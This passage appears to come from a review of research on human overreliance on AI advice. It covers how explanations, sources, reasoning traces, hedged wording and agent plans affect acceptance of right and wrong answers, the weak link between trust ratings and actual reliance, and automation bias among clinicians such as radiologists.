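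These findings are compatible with the maze results if feedback and visible errors can substitute for each other. Someone who sees a line cross a wall knows the answer is wrong without being told, but highlighted words offer no such check. People can learn only from experience which kinds of highlighting tend to accompany mistakes, and fifty reviews with eight mistakes may be too few for that. None of the 74 studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the studies that provided it may have had better results for some other reason, such as an easier task.

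## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write their answers and reasons in equally fluent prose whether the answers are right or wrong. Users receive these reasons without asking for them. In the film experiments described earlier, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to a language model almost stopped saying "I don't know", although its answers were usually wrong. Other researchers have tested whether reasons, sources, visible reasoning or hesitant wording help people reject wrong answers.

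### A written reason need not describe how the model got its answer

An explanation is plausible if readers find it coherent and convincing, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats these as separate qualities because a persuasive explanation may have little to do with what the model did.

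Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that users are poor judges of whether an explanation shows how an AI reached its answer. They showed high-school graduates answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Some participants saw that text. Others saw an argument for the answer from a second model, DeepSeek V3, which wrote it afterwards and had played no part in reaching the answer. In 83% of cases, participants shown V3's argument said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own text.

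Many users assume that the reasons a chatbot gives describe how it reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine believed its responses included a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because it wrote in steps or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea. The mistake matters most when people cannot check the reasons, because they may then accept an answer based on reasoning that never took place.

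### Explanations of used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested written explanations on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant looked at 16 online listings and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers in advance. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which assessed each price three times: from the photographs, from specifications such as mileage, and from both together. The third assessment was the overall advice, and it was correct for 12 of each participant's 16 listings.

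The experimenters divided participants into four groups of 60. Half the participants saw only the overall advice, and the other half also saw the separate photo and specification assessments. In each half, 60 people received written explanations and 60 did not. The table shows the share of correct decisions, which is the same as the share of appropriate reliance because the task had only two possible answers.

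| | No explanation | Written explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 points |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 points |

The gain across both rows was barely statistically significant. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

The gain came from people accepting more of the right advice, 74.6% with explanations and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a measurable difference. Persuasion alone could account for most of the gain. By the formula given earlier, if people accept 4.7 points more of all advice, right or wrong, from an AI that is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises by about 2.4 points. The average gain was 2.9 points. Mishra and colleagues also conclude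 that explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

All four groups would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had copied the AI. When participants overruled it, they were more than twice as likely to reject correct advice as to fix an error.

### Why agreement between two assessments persuaded people

When the photo and specification assessments of a listing agreed, people accepted 80.0% of right advice if they saw the two separately and 70.8% if they did not. But seeing them separately also reduced the share of wrong advice people rejected, from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them separately made almost no difference to either rate.

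Agreement would normally be good evidence. If two independent judges are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right when they agree is

0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 90%

Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they were not independent. Participants seem to have treated them as two sources that confirmed each other. They never learned which of their decisions were right, so they could not discover that the advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed.

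This explanation is plausible but unproven. Participants may also have followed what looked like a majority, and the experiment cannot separate the two possibilities. It is equally unclear why they ignored conflict between assessments. Nothing on the screen told them what a conflict meant, and each explanation gave reasons for its own assessment but not for why the other differed. The experiment also does not show that conflict is useless as a warning, because errors in a deployed system may well be more common when assessments conflict.

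### Sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a roughly paragraph-long explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers matched Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
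|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

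The best combination depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept behaving this way, they would give the most correct answers with sources alone when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they would do better with sources and an explanation, because they reject fewer right answers when they see an explanation. Current chatbots are above that level on most everyday questions.

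The effect of sources did not come mainly from people reading them, since 189 of the 308 participants in this experiment never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for those without links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's sources.

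People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it did not (83.3%). In one such explanation, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so a visible contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect. However, only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

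### Evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let 208 participants open the evidence with one click on the same page. The participants saw eight claims of the kind that professional fact-checkers investigate, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third had no real explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

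| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. In all three, people used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, a much better record than in Kim's experiment. One likely reason is the evidence, which participants said they had used in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. Only three people opened none of it. But every group had evidence, so the experiment did not measure how much it helped. The tasks also differed, because choosing to do more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong, and it carried no penalty for participants.

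Participants were less likely to open every document if they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Skipping documents saves time if the explanation summarises them accurately, but makes errors harder to catch if it doesn't. Participants did not always judge the documents well, either. The researchers had hidden the documents' sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

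Sun's thesis includes this experiment, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. The correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI, mentioned in the first section, also comes from these participants and should be treated with caution. Warren and colleagues report it for all participants combined, but report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups had similar trust scores and used the AI's verdicts about equally often, so the positive and negative figures can hardly both be right.

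### Reasoning shown step by step

Some language models show users the reasoning text they generate before answering, and others show a summary of it. Palod and colleagues compared both with arguments written after the answer, with 25 people in each group. Each person judged eight exam answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve unaided.

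| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgement. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against. Arguments for and against do look better at preventing overreliance, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so a drop of seven points could easily be due to chance.

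When participants rated the reasoning text as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they did not, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Text not rated helpful accompanied wrong answers somewhat more often, so it was a weak clue that the answer was wrong.

Readers also notice some flaws in reasoning far more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral situation, in words and a picture, along with a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had planted a single flaw in some of the reasoning and left the rest sound, and they asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

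| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to infer that a step is missing. Park and colleagues also examined explanations from six models and found missing steps in 56% to 68% of them, more than any other flaw. Some of those steps may have been too obvious to need stating. People who overlooked a flaw agreed with the verdict nearly as much as people who read sound reasoning (4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale), while those who spotted one agreed less (3.30). People who already disagreed may have looked harder for mistakes, so this does not prove that spotting the flaw changed their minds. Outside an experiment, readers are not usually asked to look for errors.

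People do not always prefer the layout of reasoning that best helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six formats, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants preferred reasoning that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step text. The preferred formats also led them to mark correct reasoning as wrong more often, and to trust the reasoning highly while being little inclined to check it.

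### Confident and hesitant wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident, but their agreement with the verdict and their trust hardly changed. Confident wording therefore seems to make readers less critical without making them more convinced. However, these percentages are too low to be averages for the flawed reasoning alone, so they probably include false alarms about sound reasoning. Part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms, which would be a benefit.

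Hesitant wording can greatly reduce acceptance of an AI's wrong answers if it is well placed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to only the turns on which an AI partner was wrong, and acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. In a real system, the wrong answers aren't known in advance. When hedges were instead placed according to the system's own uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong turns and 13 on right ones. Acceptance of those 13 right turns was 49%, compared with 87% without the hedge, so the misplaced hedges caused substantial underreliance.

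Language models' ordinary wording is an even poorer signal of whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a user who accepted every unhedged answer would accept most of the errors.

How much a model hedges also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that strong expressions of certainty made up 80% of GPT-4o's confidence markers in Mandarin and 42% in English, while most of its markers in Japanese expressed doubt. People's reliance also varied between languages, so a tone that suits one group of users may mislead another.

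### Approving an agent's plan before it acts

An AI agent may show its user a plan before it carries out a task, and the plan works like an explanation given in advance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can catch mistakes at that stage. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

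Three of the six plans were flawed, and most participants trusted them. He and colleagues call trust calibrated when a participant trusts a good plan or distrusts a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of participants had calibrated trust in the flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the good plans. This contrast suggests that participants approved nearly every plan.

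The measure exaggerates the problem a little. He et al. asked participants whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome but scored their answers by the quality of the plan. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still produced the right result for 78% of the people who could not intervene, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is clearer evidence. Its plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The plan never succeeded unless participants edited it, yet at least 80% of those who could not edit it trusted it.

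Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it made good plans worse. On a five-point quality scale, the average scores of the three perfect plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, while the flawed currency plan improved only from 2.0 to about 2.3. Supervising the actions helped most in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. A wrong itinerary is easier to recognise than a badly structured plan. About 23% of people who could intervene ended with a correct trip, compared with about 5% of those who could not.

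The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Current agents make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so their users will see fewer bad plans and have less reason to read each plan carefully.

### Which cues helped people reject wrong answers

Three of these experiments report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, with and without a cue. The table shows how many percentage points acceptance changed when people saw the cue.

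| Cue | Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing assessments | Mishra and colleagues | +9.2 | +12.5 |
| Written explanation | Mishra and colleagues | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Written explanation | Kim and colleagues | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Full reasoning text | Palod and colleagues | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arguments for and against | Palod and colleagues | +7.3 | −7.3 |
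| Sources | Kim and colleagues | +6.2 | −10.0 |

The cues in the first three rows only supported the answer, and none of them reduced overreliance. The cues in the last two rows could also give people reason to doubt it, since a linked page may contradict the answer and a list of objections may include a good one. Contradictions within an explanation and well-placed hedges worked the same way. These results fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. However, few participants verified much, and some seem to have needed only a reason to hesitate.

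Such cues help only if they are accurate. Fake sources would not help anyone catch an error, and a model that writes persuasive objections to its own correct answers would lead people to reject those answers. Most participants in these experiments also knew little about the questions, whereas a doctor who consults a language model about a diagnosis can check its answer against their training and the patient. Even with sources and no explanation, the non-experts in Kim's experiment agreed with 68% of the wrong answers.

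## Trust questionnaires and what they predict about behaviour

The evidence that explanations change how much people trust an AI system, and that trust changes how much they rely on it, is weaker than the frequent repetition of these claims suggests. Researchers often suppose that explanations affect reliance in this way. If they are right, a designer could use a short questionnaire to learn most of what an experiment on decisions would show.

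### How mediation analysis works

In a mediation analysis of explanations and reliance, the intermediate variable, or mediator, is trust.

```
explanation ──a──> trust ──b──> reliance
     │                             ^
     └──────────────c──────────────┘
```

In a hypothetical experiment, an explanation raises trust by half a point on a seven-point scale (path a). Among people in the same group, each extra point of trust is associated with accepting 8 percentage points more advice (path b). The effect through trust is therefore 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points. If the explanation raised acceptance by 6 points overall, the other 2 are the direct effect (path c), which includes every route except trust. The two effects can also have opposite signs. If acceptance had risen by only 1 point overall, the direct effect would be −3 points.

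The experimenter randomly assigns who sees the explanation, so differences between the groups in trust or acceptance show the explanation's effect. Trust itself isn't randomly assigned, so people who report high trust may also find the task hard or be in a hurry, and either could make them accept more advice. Reliance may also cause trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. This is a particular risk when people rate their trust after making their decisions, as when Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence after the bets.

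The calculation can give the same result in all these cases. To show that trust causes reliance, an experimenter would have to change people's trust without changing anything else that affects their decisions.

### Transparency, trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues used mediation analysis to study negative consultations, in which a person gives up a right answer after wrong advice. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. For 102 of them, the advice included an explanation of how the car's features had affected it. The AI normally classified 98% of cars correctly, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was wrong on half the cars in the experiment. Participants did not learn which of their answers were right.

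After the last car, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was (competence-based trust) and how responsible it was for the outcome. On average, they had given up 1.0 right answers because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice. The table shows the estimated paths. Each figure is the change in the second item, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the first.

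| Path | Size |
|---|---|
| Explanation → perceived transparency | 0.192 |
| Perceived transparency → trust | 0.796 |
| Perceived transparency → responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 |
| Trust → negative consultations | 0.265 |
| Responsibility given to the AI → negative consultations | 0.327 |
| Perceived transparency → negative consultations, directly | −0.255 |

Perceived transparency has an indirect effect on negative consultations of 0.211 through trust (0.796 × 0.265) and 0.217 through responsibility (0.664 × 0.327). Together these outweigh its direct effect of −0.255, so greater perceived transparency is associated with more negative consultations overall (0.173). Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people notice wrong advice, but also makes the AI seem competent and leaves people feeling less responsible for checking it.

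The randomised part of the experiment gives this account little support, though it is plausible. Receiving explanations correlated weakly with trust (0.097) and with negative consultations (0.105), and with 200 people either correlation could be due to chance. The large figures in the table all start from questionnaire answers, which the experiment did not randomise. If the model is right, the explanations added about 0.09 negative consultations per person by making the AI seem more transparent, or one extra for every 130 cars.

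The evidence that transparency directly reduces negative consultations is also weak. People who rated the AI as more transparent had slightly more negative consultations (a correlation of 0.139), and the reduction appears only in comparisons between people with equal trust and responsibility scores. Trust and transparency ratings were so closely correlated (0.774) that these comparisons rely on small differences, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

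Neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted corrections, so Matschak and colleagues also argue that explanations increase reliance without helping people correct their mistakes. But perceived transparency had a total effect of 0.174 on corrections, almost identical to its effect on negative consultations. People who found the AI transparent seem to have switched to its answer more often whether it was right or wrong, as they would if transparency persuaded them without helping them judge the answer.

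Another problem is that participants rated the AI's competence after they had adopted or ignored its answers, so they had a reason to give ratings that justified what they had done.

### Effectiveness and discomfort

Transparency may also both raise and lower trust itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, Yu and Li asked 235 people in China with work experience to imagine a job at a car company where an AI system assigned tasks to the team. Some read only the AI's decision, while others also read the reasons for it and how the AI had reached it.

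The fuller description raised perceived transparency from 4.47 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. People who saw the AI as more transparent thought it was more effective, which was associated with higher trust, but they also felt more uncomfortable with its decisions, which was associated with lower trust.

Overall, trust was 0.09 points higher with the fuller description, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.40. Multiplying the paths gives a gain in trust of 0.11 points through effectiveness and a loss of only 0.015 points through discomfort, which is much too small to explain why transparency made so little difference. Most of the offsetting loss came from a direct effect of −0.12, which the model does not explain and which could be due to chance.

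The experiment cannot show how trust affects behaviour, because participants had no advice to accept or reject. Two of the three statements used to measure trust were about relying on the AI, such as "I would heavily rely on AI system", so participants were predicting how much they would rely on it in a job they did not have.

### Ratings that do not match behaviour

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured both trust and behaviour. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with suggestions from a classifier. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets, depending on the group. Some participants saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the classifier, some saw it on random words, and some saw none. All then completed a 19-item trust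 questionnaire, and 286 gave usable answers.

Accuracy affected trust most. Every version of the 97% accurate classifier scored higher on trust than every version of the 76% accurate one, which scored higher than every version of the 3% accurate one. Highlighting the influential words never raised trust, and it lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. Yet people who saw the highlighting were the most likely to give up a right answer when that classifier was wrong.

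| Classifier | Highlighting | Average trust score | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% accurate | Random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% accurate | Influential words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 3% accurate | None | 2.0 | 9% |

From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have concluded that highlighting made people warier of the best classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people answer questionnaires attentively but may accept a suggestion without much thought.

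The behavioural figures are imprecise, though. The 97% classifier made at most one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and each group had about 32 people, so 36% represents about 11 people and 6% about two. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Participants with feedback rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Elsewhere in the research, ratings mostly matched behaviour. Where they differed, ratings tended to reflect the assistant's quality more accurately. Without feedback, people relied on good and bad assistants alike, but rated the good ones somewhat higher. People may therefore notice that an adviser is poor and still follow its advice.

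People may rely on AI they doubt partly because the alternatives also have drawbacks. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, mentioning invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking a person for help.

The basis of trust may also matter. In the drone experiment described earlier, trust based on transparency increased correct rejections, while trust based on the system's reliability reduced rejections overall, according to *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*. Two people with the same trust score could therefore handle wrong advice quite differently.

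### How closely trust and reliance go together

Patton collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used an automated system or followed its advice. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

The highest figure comes from *Trust in automation. Part II*, a 1996 paper on operators of a simulated industrial process. Its abstract reports a high positive correlation between trust and use, but Patton lists two correlations from this work, 0.71 and −0.16, each based on six people.

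In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as people's dependence on the system. A designer who made a system more reliable and surveyed users about their trust would therefore tend to overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

Trust may still matter even if it correlates only weakly with reliance across people. The same person may rely on a system less after losing trust in it, even if trusting people in general rely on it no more than others do. Imprecise questionnaires also make correlations look weaker than they are. And someone who trusts an AI may still ignore it because they trust themselves more. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability.

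Trust may be more closely related to checking than to accepting advice. In the studies that tracked eye movements, Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trusted a system more tended to look at it less. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people with higher trust also tended to make less use of the evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The −0.29 correlation needs some caution because other trust correlations from the same experiment contradict each other.

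### Trust scores under other names

Researchers use the same words for different measures, which makes the literature harder to read. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance from decisions. Twenty of these also collected subjective ratings. Eight asked about confidence, five used a standard scale of trust in automation, and four used another measure of perceived trust. Raees and Papangelis warn that such ratings do not validate a measure of reliance, and that researchers use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. The review included only experiments that measured behaviour, so its figures cannot show how often other researchers call a trust score "reliance".

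In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues correlate questionnaire scores with following the AI's recommendations, and they call the scores "subjective trust". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same correlation but calls the scores "subjective reliance". The second name makes the result sound like a correlation between two measures of reliance, although the questionnaire still measures an attitude.

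Researchers also commonly do the opposite, labelling a measure of behaviour as trust. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that researchers often count how often people agree with a model and call the result "observed trust". *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses "trust" both for people's ratings and for how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) notes that others have used weight on advice as a measure of trust, and recommends keeping the two terms apart.

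A claim that explanations "increase trust" can mean either that people felt better about a system or that they accepted more of its advice, including its mistakes. In Papenmeier's experiment, highlighting the influential words lowered trust in the best classifier under one of these definitions and raised it under the other.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking at work

Surveys can cover a much wider range of tasks than these experiments. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of tasks such as writing emails, fixing code and preparing a leaflet for patients. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in the AI's ability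 to do the task and in their own.

Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it (a coefficient of −0.69). For someone with a 59% chance, one more point corresponds to a chance of about 42%. People who were more confident in their own ability, or in their ability to evaluate the AI's output, reported critical thinking more often.

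General trust in generative AI did not predict whether people reported critical thinking (−0.01). Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI for the particular task had already captured what general trust would have explained. If so, a questionnaire about AI in general is a poor predictor of whether someone will check a particular answer. Participants also gave reasons for not thinking critically that had little to do with trust. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota, and 55 considered the task trivial.

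The survey measured what people remembered and chose to report. Lee and colleagues first showed them examples of critical thinking so that they would recognise it, which may also have encouraged them to report it. In most of the examples they gave of using AI, participants said that it reduced the effort critical thinking took. This could mean that AI helped them think, that it did the thinking for them, that they thought less critically, or that they mistook less mental effort overall for less effort in critical thinking.

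The researchers also did not check whether the AI's output was right, so the survey cannot identify overreliance. Someone who is confident that a chatbot can correct the grammar of an email may be sensible to read the result less critically. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who seldom check the output find fewer mistakes and so may become more confident.

### How much of an explanation's effect trust could carry

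A rough calculation suggests that explanations may change reliance only slightly through their effect on trust. In the car-price experiment, the correlation between receiving explanations and trust was about 0.10, and Patton's average correlation between trust and reliance is 0.15. If both were entirely causal, the effect of explanations on reliance through trust would be 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or about 0.03 standard deviations with two groups of equal size. If people's acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference would be about one point. By comparison, Kim and colleagues found that written explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points.

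The two correlations come from different tasks, and better questionnaires might give higher correlations. But even if each were twice as large, explanations would change reliance by only about four points through their effect on trust. Explanations probably affect reliance mostly in other ways, for instance by giving people a reason for an answer they could not judge themselves.

The best evidence that trust affects behaviour comes from experiments that vary a system's reliability. Patton cites several in which reliability appeared to affect reliance partly through trust. However, people also have a direct reason to follow a more reliable system, whatever their attitude to it, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of trust either. Trust probably has some influence on reliance, but the link is too weak and variable for a trust score to replace a record of people's decisions. A trust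 score is an especially poor substitute when the concern is overreliance, because people rate the system as a whole, not its right and wrong answers separately.

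## Trials with doctors and other clinicians

Clinicians, unlike most participants in the experiments so far, are experts in the task. Expertise could protect against overreliance, but it could also cause underreliance if experts trust their own judgement too much. The national security professionals in Logg's study, for example, gave little weight to anyone's advice. In trials with clinicians, more experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better, but many still follow it. There is little sign that expertise prevents underreliance.

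### How the trials work and what they leave out

In a typical trial, clinicians diagnose cases for which the researchers already know the correct diagnosis. A case may be a scan or a vignette (a short written description of a patient). The clinicians receive AI advice on some or all of the cases, and the researchers make some of that advice wrong on purpose. Often the researchers write the advice themselves instead of using a real AI.

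Participants usually can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test, and their mistakes harm nobody. They also receive more wrong advice than a good system would give them, often a quarter to a half of all the advice they see. It is hard to predict how these conditions distort the results, because frequent errors may make clinicians more cautious while the lack of consequences may make them careless.

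### Experience and wrong advice in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

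| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. They still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Across all 40 mammograms, the most experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time and the least experienced about 62%. Either group would have scored 70% by copying the AI.

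The radiologists never rated these mammograms without the AI's suggestions, so some of their errors may have been unrelated to the AI. But when the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow the suggestion than very experienced ones, which suggests that the AI influenced them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

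*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

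An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when this happened, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less closely. Part of the harm therefore occurs before radiologists weigh the AI's advice, because they cannot correct it about something they have not looked at properly.

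Some of this may be deference to advice in general rather than to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

### Agreeing with a wrong AI without being misled

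Clinicians who give the same wrong answer as an AI have not necessarily followed it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a working AI. In 120 readings, the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the match rate alone is not evidence of severe overreliance.

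In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses where the AI was wrong can have been right without it, so the pathologists lost at least 31% of their right answers in these cases. They were not very good at resisting the AI's errors, but this did little damage because those 120 readings made up only 2.3% of the 5,264 with AI. Across all 5,264, pathologists corrected 477 diagnoses that they had got wrong without the AI, and got 32 wrong that they had got right without it.

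### Experts under time pressure

Clinicians often work in a hurry. In a 2023 editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a group led by Rohan Khera of Yale University predicted that time pressure would compound the errors caused by automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

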